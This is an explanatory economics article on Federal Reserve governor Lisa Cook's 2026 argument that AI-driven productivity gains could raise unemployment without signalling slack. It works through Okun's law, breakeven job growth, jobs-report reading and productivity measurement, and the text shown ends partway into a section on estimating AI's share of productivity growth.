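# Lisa Cook's argument that unemployment can rise in an AI productivity boom without signaling a weak economy

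## What Cook said and the terms it uses

On 24 February 2026 Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, described how artificial intelligence (AI) could raise unemployment while the economy kept growing well. The Fed usually responds to rising unemployment by cutting interest rates. Cook argued that in this case rate cuts might not reduce unemployment without also adding to inflation, because the new unemployment might not be slack. Slack means workers and capacity left idle because spending is too low. More spending could put them to use without raising inflation.

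Cook (2026), in *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel*, put the argument in one paragraph of a short talk to the National Association for Business Economics in Washington. Its steps, with her qualifications kept, run as follows:

1. AI continues to raise labor productivity, the output of an hour's work. Cook put an "if" in front of this.
2. Economic growth could then remain strong.
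3. Meanwhile churn in the labor market, with people losing jobs and looking for others, raises unemployment.
4. That rise "may not indicate increased slack".
5. Rate cuts may then be unable to relieve the unemployment without adding to inflationary pressure, which would leave the Fed with a trade-off between the two.
6. Education and workforce policy may suit the problem better, since governments can aim it at the people affected. Cook still saw some role for the Fed.

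The rest of Cook's argument depends on her claim that the new unemployment may not be slack. If it is slack, the Fed can respond as it ordinarily would, by cutting rates.

Cook said twice that it was too early to see the exact contours of the change, but her phrase "if AI continues to raise productivity" assumes that AI has already begun to do so. *Cook Says Fed May Not Be Able to Counter AI-Driven Job Loss* (Curran, 2026, Bloomberg) reports that she said in the panel discussion afterwards that AI's effect might take five to ten years to appear in economy-wide productivity statistics. If she is right, nobody may be able to confirm the first step of her argument from national data for some years.

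Cook offered two early signs that the transition had begun. Demand for labor had fallen in certain occupations, most notably coding, where AI has advanced a great deal. Unemployment among recent college graduates had also risen over the last few years, "at a time when" some employers were handing entry-level tasks to AI, though she did not say that one caused the other. She also noted that overall unemployment was still low, at 4.3 percent, and that layoffs were few. The two signs bear on whether AI displaces some workers, but not on whether the resulting unemployment would be slack. Cook gave no evidence on the second question; she was reasoning about a situation that had not yet arisen.

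Cook (2026) had already made part of the argument in *Economic Outlook*, a speech she gave in Miami on 4 February, before the one in Washington. She warned that "job destruction may precede job creation", so unemployment might rise while the economy adjusts. She also worried that the costs of AI investment could come before the productivity gains that would hold prices down. In the same speech she applied the test of slack, whether more spending would cure the problem, to the gloom of American consumers in an economy she judged solid. She listed uncertainty about AI and jobs, the high cost of housing and five years of high inflation among the causes. She called these concerns real but did not think they revealed slack that the Fed's usual tools could reduce.

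Cook was also concerned about inflation, which she put at an estimated 2.9 percent for 2025, above the 2 percent target. She said progress toward the target had essentially stalled. Unemployment was 4.4 percent in December, well below its 6.2 percent average over the fifty years before the pandemic. In late January, the Fed had kept its main interest rate at 3.5 to 3.75 percent (Federal Reserve, 2026), a decision Cook had supported.

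Cook is an economist who studied innovation for two decades before she joined the Fed. She joined its Board of Governors in May 2022 from a professorship at Michigan State University, and her term runs to January 2038, according to the College of Charleston's biographical page *Lisa D. Cook*. She was still in office in November 2026, although President Donald Trump had been trying to fire her since August 2025, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). Cook has one of twelve votes on the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets interest rates. The other voters are the other six governors, the president of the New York Fed and four other regional Fed presidents. In a footnote to each February speech, Cook says that the views are her own.

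### The Fed's two goals and how a rate cut works

Congress has told the Fed to pursue maximum employment and stable prices, two goals usually called the dual mandate. The FOMC explains how it interprets them in the Federal Reserve's *Statement on Longer Run Goals* (2026). It aims for inflation of 2 percent a year, measured by the price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE), which covers the goods and services that consumers buy. It sets no numerical goal for employment. It defines maximum employment as the highest level that the economy can sustain with stable prices, and says that this level is not directly measurable and changes over time, largely for reasons unrelated to monetary policy.

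Cook's argument is consistent with that definition. If AI lowers the level of employment compatible with stable prices, even for a few years, unemployment can rise without the Fed falling short of its mandate.

The same action usually serves both goals. Weak spending raises unemployment and lowers inflation, and a rate cut helps with both. But the FOMC has one main instrument for its two objectives, as the economist Fernando Martin explained in the St. Louis Fed's *How Does the Fed Interpret and Pursue the Dual Mandate?* (2026). This becomes a problem when unemployment and inflation are both too high. In that case, the Federal Reserve promises a "balanced approach", which means weighing how far each is from where it should be and how long each will take to return. Cook's trade-off would be such a case.

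The Fed's instrument is the federal funds rate, the interest rate banks charge one another for overnight loans. The Fed steers it by changing the interest it pays on banks' balances at the Fed, since a bank is unlikely to lend for less than it can earn there. A cut affects the economy in several ways, according to the Federal Reserve's *Monetary Policy*, a guide for the general public. Short-term loans become cheaper almost at once. Mortgages and other long-term loans also become cheaper if people expect rates to stay low. Households then buy more cars and appliances, and homeowners who refinance have more money to spend. Share prices tend to rise, and people who feel wealthier spend more. Firms go ahead with projects that were slightly unprofitable at the old rate. If the dollar falls, American goods also become cheaper abroad. Firms with more orders need more staff, so unemployment falls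 after a lag.

These channels all work through spending, which is why Cook spoke of "demand-side" policy. Such policy works best when businesses lack customers. A restaurant that laid off waiters because its tables were empty can rehire them when the tables fill, with little reason to raise wages or prices. But if a software firm laid off coders because AI writes the code, extra spending will bring it more orders, which it may fill with more computing power and no more coders. The spending also reaches businesses that are short of nurses or electricians, and they bid up wages and raise prices while the coders stay out of work. Economists call the coders' unemployment structural, meaning that it persists because workers' skills, location or expectations do not match the available jobs. Real cases are less clear-cut, because enough spending can also lead employers to train people they would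 otherwise have passed over.

### What the unemployment rate counts

The unemployment rate by itself does not show whether people lost their jobs because of weak spending or new technology, because the monthly household survey it comes from does not sort them that way. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Frequently Asked Questions*, people are unemployed if they have no job, have actively looked for one in the previous four weeks and are available to start. People waiting for recall from a temporary layoff also count, whether or not they have looked. The employed and the unemployed together make up the labor force, and the unemployment rate is the share of the labor force that is unemployed.

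The rules also leave out some of the people Cook had in mind. A former programmer who does a few hours of paid delivery work in the survey week counts as employed. One who enrolls in a training course and doesn't apply for jobs is outside the labor force, because the Bureau does not count training as looking for work. At a rate of 4.3 percent, 43 of every 1,000 people in the labor force are unemployed. If ten of them stopped looking, the rate would drop to 33 in 990, or 3.3 percent, even though nobody had found a job. Cook allowed for this when she said that displacement might lower labor force participation as well as raise unemployment. The headline unemployment rate could therefore reflect only part of the work lost to AI.

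### The natural rate, the neutral rate and slack

Economists treat unemployment above the natural rate of unemployment, written u*, as a sign of slack. The natural rate is the unemployment rate at which inflation is stable. The Congressional Budget Office's *Noncyclical Rate of Unemployment (NROU)* defines it as the unemployment that arises from every source except swings in total spending. Some unemployment of that sort always exists, partly because finding a job takes time.

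Suppose u* starts at 4.2 percent and unemployment rises from 4.3 to 5.3 percent. If u* does not change, the gap between the two widens from 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, and the Fed has good reason to cut rates. If AI raises u* to 5.2 percent, the gap is still 0.1 points, and rate cuts can safely undo almost none of the increase in unemployment. Cook did not mention u* on 24 February, but this example expresses her claim about slack in standard terms.

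Nobody can observe u*, so it has to be estimated. In *Assessing Maximum Employment*, a speech she gave while a Fed governor, Kugler (2025) compared three kinds of estimate for the end of 2024. Models based on the age and skills of the population gave 4.1 to 4.3 percent, a model that also used inflation gave about 5 percent, and one that compared job seekers with job openings gave 4.2 percent. The spread between these estimates is almost as large as the rise in the example. Kugler also recalled that in the 1970s the Fed was slow to see that u* had risen as young baby boomers entered the workforce. It therefore overestimated slack and kept policy too loose, which added to that decade's inflation. If Cook is right, the Fed could make the same mistake in an AI boom. But Kugler also noted that u* moves less than unemployment does, which is a reason not to assume that a quick rise in unemployment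 is a rise in u*.

The neutral rate, or r*, is the inflation-adjusted interest rate that neither stimulates nor restrains the economy. Economists also have to estimate this rate. A policy rate holds spending back when it is above neutral and encourages spending when it is below. The second issue Cook raised in Washington was how AI might change the neutral rate.

The matching terms for output are potential output, which is what the economy can sustain without pushing inflation up, and the output gap, which is actual output minus potential as a percentage of potential. A negative gap means slack. A slowdown is a fall in the growth of output, so an economy can have slack even while it is growing. After the financial crisis of 2007–09, growth resumed, but unemployment took eight years to return to its earlier low, as Kugler pointed out, and there was slack for much of that time. Hiring can also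 slow without slack building up. In Miami, Cook said that employers had added only 50,000 jobs a month in November and December, and she thought the cause was probably a smaller supply of workers, due to immigration policy and demographics.

Some press coverage confused slack with a slowdown. Asia Business Daily's *Fed Weighs AI’s Impact* reports Cook as saying that higher unemployment may not signal "an economic downturn", but her word was "slack". With that change, the statement only repeats her assumption of strong growth. Her claim about slack goes further, and strong growth does not establish it. An economy that grows by 3 percent can still leave people idle if it could have grown by 4 percent.

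### Reception

Bloomberg's headline, "Cook Says Fed May Not Be Able to Counter AI-Driven Job Loss", kept her "may" but left out inflation. Cook had acknowledged that rate cuts might reduce the unemployment while adding to inflationary pressure, but someone who read only the headline would think she meant that cuts might not work at all. Curran's story beneath it quoted her in full. A second article from the same Korean newspaper, Asia Business Daily, titled *Even If AI Pushes Unemployment Higher, the Fed May Not Cut Rates*, said she described a "trap" in which the Fed could not cut. She had described a trade-off, in which the Fed could still choose to cut rates.

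Cook's remarks drew more attention because of their timing. On the Sunday before, a small firm named Citrini Research had published an essay set in 2028, in which AI agents replace much of the white-collar workforce and consumer spending collapses. Citrini said the essay was not a prediction, but on Monday 23 February the Dow Jones share index fell by more than 800 points, a drop that DePorre (2026), in *Global Intelligence Crisis Takes the Market Down*, blamed mainly on the essay. Cook spoke the next morning. She and Citrini described different economies, though it was easy to hear the two as one warning. Spending holds up in Cook's scenario, whereas in Citrini's, people who lose their jobs stop buying and so put others out of work. That loss of demand is slack by definition and the usual case for cutting interest rates.

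Christopher Waller, another Fed governor, spoke at a separate event that Tuesday and said the Citrini essay overstated the danger to jobs. Derby of Reuters quoted him as saying he was "not a doom and gloomer" about AI, though he granted that its implications for workers may be "unsettling". He did not discuss the outlook for monetary policy or respond to Cook's point about rate cuts.

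## Working out when unemployment rises in a growing economy

Cook's scenario combines strong growth with rising unemployment, and simple arithmetic shows when the two occur together. An economy's output equals labor productivity times the total hours people work. If each worker's average hours stay the same, then for small changes:

employment growth ≈ output growth − productivity growth

The unemployment rate rises when employment grows more slowly than the labor force. Unemployment can therefore rise in a growing economy if output growth is less than the sum of productivity growth and labor force growth.

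An invented example shows how large the effect can be. In a labor force of 1,000 people, 957 have jobs and 43 do not, so the unemployment rate is 4.3 percent. Over a year, output grows by 3 percent and productivity by 3.5 percent, so employers need about 0.5 percent fewer workers and employment falls to 952. The labor force grows by 0.5 percent, to 1,005. That leaves 53 people unemployed, or about 5.3 percent. Output would have had to grow by 4 percent to keep the unemployment rate at 4.3 percent.

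Only about half of the ten extra unemployed people are due to lost jobs, and the rest are due to labor force growth without new jobs to match. Employers could cause this increase without laying anyone off, by not replacing some retirees.

Employers could also shorten the working week. If average hours fell by 0.5 percent, all 957 workers would keep their jobs and unemployment would reach only 4.8 percent. American employers have not been doing this. The average private-sector workweek rose from 34.2 hours in October 2025 to 34.4 a year later, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026).

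The equation holds by definition, so it cannot show that productivity caused the fall in employment. Firms that need fewer hours of work to make each product may cut prices, sell more and hire. Cook's scenario requires sales to grow, but by less than the sum of productivity growth and labor force growth.

### Okun's law

Faster growth usually comes with falling unemployment, a pattern that the economist Arthur Okun reported in 1962. Ball, Leigh and Loungani (2013), in *Okun's Law*, tested it on American data from 1948 to 2011, in this form:

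U − U\* = β × (Y − Y\*)

The left side is unemployment minus its natural rate, and the bracket is the output gap in percent. They found that β was between −0.4 and −0.5 in the United States, so when output is 1 percent below potential, unemployment tends to be almost half a percentage point above its natural rate. The fit was close, and they found no evidence that β had changed over the decades.

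If the natural rate is constant, the change in unemployment over a year equals β times the difference between output growth and potential growth. With β at −0.45 and potential growth at 2 percent, output growth of 3 percent should lower unemployment from 4.3 percent to about 3.9 percent. But in the worked example, productivity and the labor force together grow by 4 percent. If all of that counts as potential output, which depends on whether the new unemployment is slack, output growth of 3 percent is one point below potential, and unemployment should rise to about 4.8 percent. A forecaster who missed the jump in productivity would predict a fall in unemployment instead of a rise.

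Okun's law gives a smaller rise than the 5.3 percent from the arithmetic because hours and the labor force can change. Ball and colleagues explain that firms adjust hours and effort first because hiring and firing are costly, and that some people stop looking for work when jobs are scarce. But they estimated β mainly from swings in demand, and a wave of automation might not follow the same pattern.

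The growth rate needed to hold unemployment steady therefore rises and falls with productivity and population growth. In *Unboxing Okun's Relation Between Economic Growth and Unemployment Rate*, Peláez-Herreros reached the same result from US data for 1948 to 2024, finding that growth in the working-age population and in output per hour determines the constant term in Okun's equation.

However, strong growth with rising unemployment doesn't prove that productivity has jumped. The United States had both between mid-2022 and late 2025, and the usual negative relationship between growth and changes in unemployment turned slightly positive. In the Cleveland Fed's *Reconciling Recent Strong Output Growth with Rising Unemployment* (2026), Dylan Jacobs and Pawel Krolikowski added the previous two quarters of growth and unemployment changes to the equation relating the two. The apparent break disappeared,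 and the remaining errors were of ordinary size. Employers take time to respond to sales, so some of the rise in unemployment may have been a delayed effect of earlier weak quarters.

### How slower hiring raises unemployment without layoffs

The unemployment rate also depends on how quickly people lose jobs and find them. Let *s* be the share of employed people who lose their jobs each month and *f* the share of unemployed people who find one. Unemployment settles where the two flows are equal, so that *s* × (1 − *u*) = *f* × *u*. Solving for *u* gives:

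u = s / (s + f)

Suppose that *s* is 1.2 percent and *f* is 26.7 percent. Unemployment is then 1.2 / 27.9, or 4.3 percent. If employers hire more slowly, so that *f* drops to 21.5 percent while *s* stays the same, unemployment rises to 1.2 / 22.7, or 5.3 percent, even though layoffs have not increased. Most of the rise comes in the first six months.

For layoffs alone to have the same effect, *s* would have to rise from 1.2 to about 1.5 percent. With 164 million Americans in work, nearly half a million more people would lose their jobs every month, which would be much easier to notice than a hiring slowdown. One sign of a hiring slowdown is that people stay unemployed for longer. In this example, the share of the unemployed who have been out of work for more than six months rises from about 16 to 23 percent.

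*A Somber Equilibrium* (Foran and Palucci, 2026) describes the recent U.S. labor market as "low-hire, low-fire", with little hiring and few layoffs roughly offsetting each other. The rate at which people leave unemployment has declined since July 2023, according to the Richmond Fed. In November 2026, 28 percent of the unemployed had been looking for work for at least 27 weeks. Laura Ullrich of the job site Indeed said this was the highest share outside a recession since 1950 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *'Welcome to the new zero'*). These figures do not show that AI is the cause.

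The formula leaves out the many people who enter or leave the labor force. Of the 7.1 million unemployed in October 2026, 3.1 million had started or resumed looking for work after time outside the labor force, slightly fewer than the number who had lost a job or finished a temporary one. Slow hiring affects both groups, but layoff figures don't count people entering the labor force.

### How labor supply can hide or mimic the effect

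Changes in the labor force can hide the effect Cook describes or produce something that looks like it. Every economy in the table starts with 4.3 percent unemployment and grows by 3 percent.

| Case | Productivity | Employment | Labor force | Unemployment after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worked economy | +3.5% | −0.5% | +0.5% | 5.3% |
| Same, but the labor force stops growing | +3.5% | −0.5% | 0% | 4.8% |
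| Same, but the labor force shrinks | +3.5% | −0.5% | −0.5% | 4.3% |
| Ordinary productivity, many new workers | +2% | +1% | +2% | 5.2% |

The unemployment rate doesn't change if the labor force shrinks at the same rate as employment. A surge of new workers can raise it by nearly a percentage point, even without an unusual gain in productivity.

The jobs report for November 2026, published on 4 December, showed how much the size of the labor force affects the unemployment rate. Payrolls fell by 6,000, though forecasters had expected a gain of about 90,000, yet unemployment fell from 4.1 to 4.0 percent. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the labor force shrank by about 178,000 in the month and by 1 million over the year.

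The payroll figure comes from a survey of employers, while the unemployment rate comes from a survey of households. In the household survey, employment rose by 22,000 and the labor force shrank by 178,000, so the number of unemployed people fell by 200,000. With the same employment and a steady labor force, the rate would have stayed at 4.1 percent, so almost all of the improvement came from the smaller labor force.

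But one month's figure is weak evidence that workers are giving up. The labor force had grown by 421,000 in October, so it was still larger in November than in September. The household survey is also imprecise enough that the Bureau of Labor Statistics treats a monthly change in employment as statistically significant only if it reaches about 650,000.

The change over the year is more informative. *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026) reports 7.8 million unemployed people in November 2025 and 6.9 million a year later. Since the labor force shrank by about 1 million, employment must have been roughly flat. A 0.5 percent fall in employment, as in the worked example, would have meant about 800,000 fewer jobs. The comparison is rough because the Bureau updates its population estimates every January, which can change the estimated size of the labor force even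 if the actual size hasn't changed.

Economists drew opposite conclusions from the report. Rainey quotes Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics, who called it "awesomely strong" because employers were running out of people to hire, and Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union, who called it "shockingly weak". Wage growth gives Long's view some support. Hourly pay rose 3 percent over the year, the slowest pace since May 2021, and employers competing for scarce workers would normally have to raise pay faster.

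### Breakeven job growth

Breakeven job growth is the number of jobs employers must add each month to hold the unemployment rate steady. The Chicago Fed's *Reading the Labor Market When Population Is a Moving Target* (2026) derives it from a trend level of payrolls:

working-age population × trend participation rate × (1 − u\*) × survey adjustment

The participation rate is the share of the population in the labor force, and the adjustment converts household employment into payroll jobs. Breakeven is how much the result changes each month.

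In October 2026, the population aged 16 and over grew by 128,000. At that month's labor force participation rate of 61.9 percent and unemployment rate of 4.1 percent, the economy would need roughly 76,000 more jobs to keep the unemployment rate steady. But participation is also falling as the population ages, because older people are less likely to work. The Kansas City Fed uses a participation rate of 62.3 percent for 2026 and 61.1 percent for 2034. A decline at that pace would reduce the number of jobs needed each month by about 33,000, to 43,000 before the survey adjustment.

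Immigration has changed much faster than aging. Cheremukhin, Wilson and Zhou estimate in *Break-even employment declines as unauthorized immigration outflows continue*, a Dallas Fed analysis, that breakeven job growth peaked at about 250,000 a month in 2023, fell to 10,000 by July 2025 and averaged −3,000 from August to December. They also estimate that 55,000 more unauthorized immigrants left the country than entered it each month in the second half of 2025.

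Estimates of breakeven job growth for 2026 vary, mostly because nobody has reliable current data on immigration. *Labor force growth, breakeven employment, and potential GDP growth* (Murray and Vidangos, 2026) puts it near zero. Foran and Palucci put it at 30,000 to 40,000 jobs a month. Lichtenberg reports figures of 20,000 from Bank of America and 50,000 from Oxford Economics. Alexander Bick's *Breakeven Employment Growth* (St. Louis Fed, 2026) gives a range of 15,000 to 87,000. The low end assumes that 77,000 more people leave the country than arrive each month, and the high end assumes a net inflow of 48,000.

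Part of the disagreement, over how to treat labor force participation, bears directly on Cook's argument. Cheremukhin and colleagues base their breakeven estimate on the recent trend in participation. If they hold participation constant, their estimate for the end of 2025 rises from about zero to 30,000. They acknowledge that it is hard to tell in real time how much of the fall in participation reflects economic conditions. If workers displaced by AI stopped looking for jobs, this method would lower the breakeven figure, and weak hiring would seem consistent with a balanced labor market.

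The Dallas and Chicago banks also disagree about 2025. Cheremukhin and colleagues considered the low job growth late that year consistent with a balanced labor market, while the Chicago Fed finds that payroll growth was below breakeven in 2025 and above it in the second quarter of 2026. The unemployment rate fits the Chicago account better, since it fell from 4.5 percent in November 2025 to 4.0 percent a year later.

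With breakeven job growth near zero, a month of falling payrolls is now weak evidence of a downturn. Axios' *The labor market's new norm swings between job gains and losses* (2026) quotes Murray and Vidangos as saying that monthly declines as large as 100,000 would not be unusual in 2026. *Population Growth and Labor Market Fragility* (de Soyres, Fleck and colleagues, 2026) compared states before the recessions that began between 1980 and 2007. Employment fell in about 40 percent of months in the states with the slowest population growth, nearly twice the share in the fastest-growing ones. Yet unemployment rose by similar amounts in both groups once a recession came.

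The Sahm rule, a common recession test based on unemployment rather than payrolls, could give a false alarm in an AI boom of the kind Cook described. The rule signals a recession when the three-month average of the unemployment rate rises at least half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. The economy in the worked example would trigger it within the year, even though output grew by 3 percent.

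### Why payroll figures change later

The first payroll figure for any month is provisional. The Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys about 119,000 businesses and government agencies, then revises its estimate in each of the next two months as late replies come in. Once a year, it corrects the level of employment using unemployment insurance records, which cover nearly all jobs. This benchmark revision accounts for business openings and closings that the survey missed.

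In *Labor Market Data*, a speech he gave the day before Cook spoke in Washington, Waller (2026) showed how much these corrections can matter. Official figures at the time showed 181,000 new jobs in 2025, or 15,000 a month. Waller compared the published payroll figures with the insurance records available up to mid-2025 and concluded that the figures for April to December were still too high. He said payrolls had probably fallen in 2025, which had happened outside a recession in only two other years since 1945.

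Later evidence makes that fall look unlikely. To turn a gain of 181,000 into a loss, the Bureau would have to remove an average of more than 20,000 jobs a month over those nine months. *Jobs Revisions Show Small Loss, Manufacturing Among Big Losers* (Baker, 2026) reports that the Bureau's preliminary benchmark revision, published in August 2026, removed only 79,000 jobs for the whole year to March 2026. The two previous revisions had removed 898,000 and 598,000. Spread evenly, the new revision removes about 7,000 jobs a month, which would leave a gain of roughly 120,000 for 2025. The final revision is due in February 2027, according to *The Preliminary Benchmark Revision Estimate* (Berger, 2026). Berger had thought an upward revision more likely, so even specialists find these corrections hard to predict.

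Waller was also unsure whether the 130,000 new jobs reported for January 2026 reflected a real improvement, and called it close to a coin flip. Nearly all of the jobs were in health care and social assistance, and the payroll firm ADP had counted only 22,000 new private-sector jobs, compared with the Bureau's 172,000. The next report showed a loss of 92,000 jobs in February.

His reading of 2025 also depended on the labor force. In February he said it had grown by 2.9 million during the year, far more than payrolls, which made the job market look weak. By April he was describing it as flat in 2025, according to GSFM's *Average Monthly Potential Labor Force Growth By Year* (2026). On that view, almost no job growth was needed to keep unemployment steady, and he was willing to leave interest rates alone.

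### How to read one jobs report

The following steps use the November 2026 report as the example.

1. Average payroll growth over three months, using the revised figures. The Bureau cut its estimates for September and October by 78,000, which left 147,000 for the two months together. With November's loss of 6,000, the average is 47,000 a month. The previous report had given an average of 137,000 for August to October.
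2. Compare the average with a range of breakeven estimates. A figure of 47,000 lies between zero and 87,000, so payrolls were growing at about the pace that keeps unemployment steady.
3. Allow for sampling error. A one-month payroll change needs to reach about 122,000 to be statistically significant. November's loss of 6,000 therefore doesn't rule out a true gain of 90,000.
4. Work out whether employment or the labor force moved the unemployment rate. In November it was almost entirely the labor force.
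5. Check who left. Aging cannot explain a fall in participation among people aged 25 to 54. The number of people outside the labor force who want a job, 6.0 million in October, is another guide to hidden unemployment.
6. Look at hiring and layoffs separately. Few layoffs and a large share of long-term unemployed point to slow hiring.
7. Wait for the output data before attributing anything to productivity. A jobs report covers employment, hours and the labor force, but not output. If employment is weak, only the quarterly output figures can show whether growth slowed or firms produced more with fewer hours.

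## Judging whether productivity growth has really risen

Cook's argument applies only if AI keeps raising productivity. U.S. output per hour has grown faster since the pandemic than in the dozen years before it, but most economists who have estimated AI's share of the increase have found it small.

### How the Bureau of Labor Statistics measures output per hour

The Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates labor productivity by dividing an index of inflation-adjusted output by an index of hours worked. Its headline figure covers nonfarm businesses, which produce about 76 percent of gross domestic product (GDP), according to *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The figure leaves out government, nonprofit institutions, households and farms. Most of the data on hours come from the employer survey that also produces the payroll figures. Employers report the hours they pay for, so the Bureau subtracts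 paid leave and adds off-the-clock work. It takes the hours of self-employed people from the household survey.

Cook's arithmetic uses productivity growth across the whole economy, which is 3.5 percent in the worked example. The headline figure covers only nonfarm business, about three-quarters of the economy. The rest includes government, where measured productivity changes little because statisticians value most government services at what they cost to provide. If productivity outside nonfarm business did not grow at all, the headline figure would have to reach roughly 4.6 percent to match the example.

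Output per hour also reflects many influences. The Bureau lists technology, capital investment, the use of capacity, the organization of production, managerial skill, and the characteristics and effort of the workforce. A rise in output per hour does not show which of these changed.

### The figures for 2026 and how they change

Output per hour rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). An annual rate is how much something would change in a year at the same pace, so the actual rise over the three months was about 0.9 percent. Output grew at an annual rate of 3.7 percent and hours at 0.1 percent. Productivity was up 2.1 percent from a year earlier, which matches the growth for 2025 as a whole but is slower than the 3.0 percent CME Group's *US: Productivity and Costs* gives for 2024.

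Since the end of 2019, productivity has grown by an average of 2.2 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent from 2007 to 2019. After almost seven years, output per hour is nearly 5 percent higher than it would have been at the old pace. But the old pace was unusually slow. The average since 1947 is 2.1 percent, so growth has returned to normal.

Measured productivity growth also depends on the starting date. Haver Analytics' *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, which covers the third quarter of 2025, put growth since the beginning of 2023 at 2.7 percent a year. Productivity had fallen in 2022, so an average that begins in 2023 includes the rebound.

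The Bureau often revises these figures heavily. The table shows annual rates for five recent quarters.

| Quarter | Earlier estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| Q3 2025 | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| Q4 2025 | 2.8% | 1.6% |
| Q1 2026 | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Q2 2026 | 1.4% | 2.1% |

The average revision, up or down, was 0.7 percentage points, as large as the difference between the pre-pandemic average and the current average. A revision to a single quarter changes growth over the year by only about one-fourth as much, so the yearly figure is a better guide.

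Some revisions to productivity growth come from the jobs data. In March 2026, shortly after a payroll benchmark revision removed 898,000 jobs, the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimates of hours worked for six quarters in 2024 and 2025. It left output unchanged, so estimated productivity growth went up, and the average since 2019 rose from 2.0 to 2.2 percent. The next benchmark should matter less, because the preliminary estimate of the job revision is much smaller.

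### Why a change in the trend is hard to see

Shifts in productivity growth look obvious in hindsight but take years to distinguish from ordinary ups and downs. John Williams, the president of the New York Fed, calls this the recognition problem in *Productivity Growth and the Challenge of Real-Time Policymaking* (2026), a speech he gave in Reykjavík in May. Growth over a year has ranged from −2 to 7 percent. Williams finds two long periods when it averaged about 3 percent a year, from the end of the Second World War to the early 1970s and from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s. At other times it averaged about 1.5 percent. The current average of 2.2 percent is almost halfway between those two rates.

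To estimate the trend, Williams uses a Kalman filter, a standard method for separating a signal from noise. In its simplest form, it updates the estimate like this:

new trend = old trend + gain × (latest growth − old trend)

The gain is a number between 0 and 1. When the data are noisy, the gain is small, because any one surprise is probably noise. Suppose, for illustration, that true growth jumps from 1.5 to 3 percent and stays there, and that the gain is 0.15 a year. The estimated trend is 1.7 percent after one year and 2.3 percent after five. The estimate takes more than four years to close half the gap, even without noise in the data.

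Professional forecasters have been about as slow. In the 1970s, the president's Council of Economic Advisers lowered its estimate of the trend gradually, then cut it sharply in 1979, many years after the slowdown began. Williams finds that the filter's estimates have closely tracked the Survey of Professional Forecasters over the past 35 years. He thinks the data justify caution, so he doesn't attribute the delay to a failure of imagination.

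The delay in recognizing faster growth affects the economy as well as forecasts. Businesses and households at first take a rise in productivity for a one-time gain, so a lasting increase initially has much the same effects as a temporary one. Williams illustrated this with the New York Fed's model of the economy. If everyone in the model recognizes faster growth at once, they feel richer and want to consume more and work less. Real interest rates jump, hours worked dip and investment falls sharply, unlike in past productivity booms. If people recognize the change gradually, consumption and investment grow faster, the dip in hours is much smaller, and interest rates rise later.

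The dip in hours resembles Cook's scenario but has a different cause. In that simulation, wages and prices adjust freely, and people work less because they can afford more leisure. Cook was concerned with people who want work but cannot find it. Williams chose not to speculate about AI in the speech, and his simulations neither support nor contradict her claim about displaced workers.

### Gains that can look like the work of AI

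Building data centers adds to output before AI makes anyone more efficient. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve Board staff paper, documents a sharp rise in spending on the buildings and the chips and other equipment inside them. Construction and domestic equipment count toward GDP, but imported chips do not. Data-center work can raise average output per hour just by becoming a larger part of the economy. Suppose people work 1,000 hours and produce $100 an hour, and the economy then adds five hours of data-center work that produces $300 an hour. Average output rises to about $101 an hour, a gain of 1 percent, although nobody in the original jobs produces more.

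Cook's argument depends on the source of the productivity gain. Her scenario requires businesses to need fewer workers for the same output, whereas a construction boom increases the demand for workers.

The business cycle has a similar effect, because firms adjust effort before they hire, so output per hour rises when sales pick up. In 2001, Basu, Fernald and Shapiro asked whether the productivity surge of the late 1990s came from a technological revolution, good luck or firms working people and equipment harder in a boom, and wrote that only time could settle it. Short-run swings in 2025 were too large for technology to explain. In the business sector including farms, productivity fell at a 1.0 percent rate in the first quarter, then rose at rates of 4.5 and 5.2 percent in the next two, while hours barely changed.

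The San Francisco Fed publishes a measure of productivity that removes the effect of running people and machines harder. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, reports that this measure grew by 0.2 percent over the year, compared with a headline rate of 1.8 percent for the fourth quarter of 2025. The comparison exaggerates the difference because it sets growth over a year beside an annualized quarterly rate, and because the page Frey links to is about total factor productivity, which also removes the effect of additional equipment. Even so, the low figure is a reason to doubt that AI had much effect on efficiency in 2025.

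Weak hiring is another possible explanation. In Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026), Matthew Martin of Oxford Economics said that slow labor force growth was holding down total hours while output kept rising. Employers who can't find workers, or are too uncertain to hire them, may drop their least valuable activities or get more from their existing staff. Measured productivity then rises because hiring is weak, which is the reverse of the causation in Cook's argument.

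But a frozen job market can also hold productivity back. Nicole Cervi of Wells Fargo pointed out that people who change jobs often move to work that suits their skills better, so productivity might have grown faster with more job-switching. The net effect of weak hiring is therefore uncertain. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) interpreted the gap between output and hours as an "emerging structural shift", and named better allocation of workers and early AI adoption among the possible causes. A few quarters of data are weak evidence of a structural shift, since Williams found that such shifts take a long time to recognize.

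A change in the mix of workers can also change average output per hour. If a team has eight experienced people who each produce $100 an hour and two beginners who each produce $50, the average is $90. If the beginners leave and the employer doesn't replace them, the average rises 11 percent, to $100, while the team's total output falls. Similarly, national output per hour jumped in the spring of 2020, when hotels and restaurants laid off many low-paid workers. This could cause confusion in an AI transition, because a loss of entry-level jobs would raise measured productivity even if AI didn't cause the loss.

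### Estimates of AI's share

Economists usually look for the effect of a new technology by splitting productivity growth into parts:

labor productivity growth ≈ growth in total factor productivity + effect of more capital per hour + effect of a more skilled workforce

Total factor productivity is the output an economy gets from given amounts of labor and capital. If AI helps people do more with the same equipment, total factor productivity should rise. But it is calculated as a remainder, so it also reflects measurement errors and the business cycle, unless economists adjust for the cycle.

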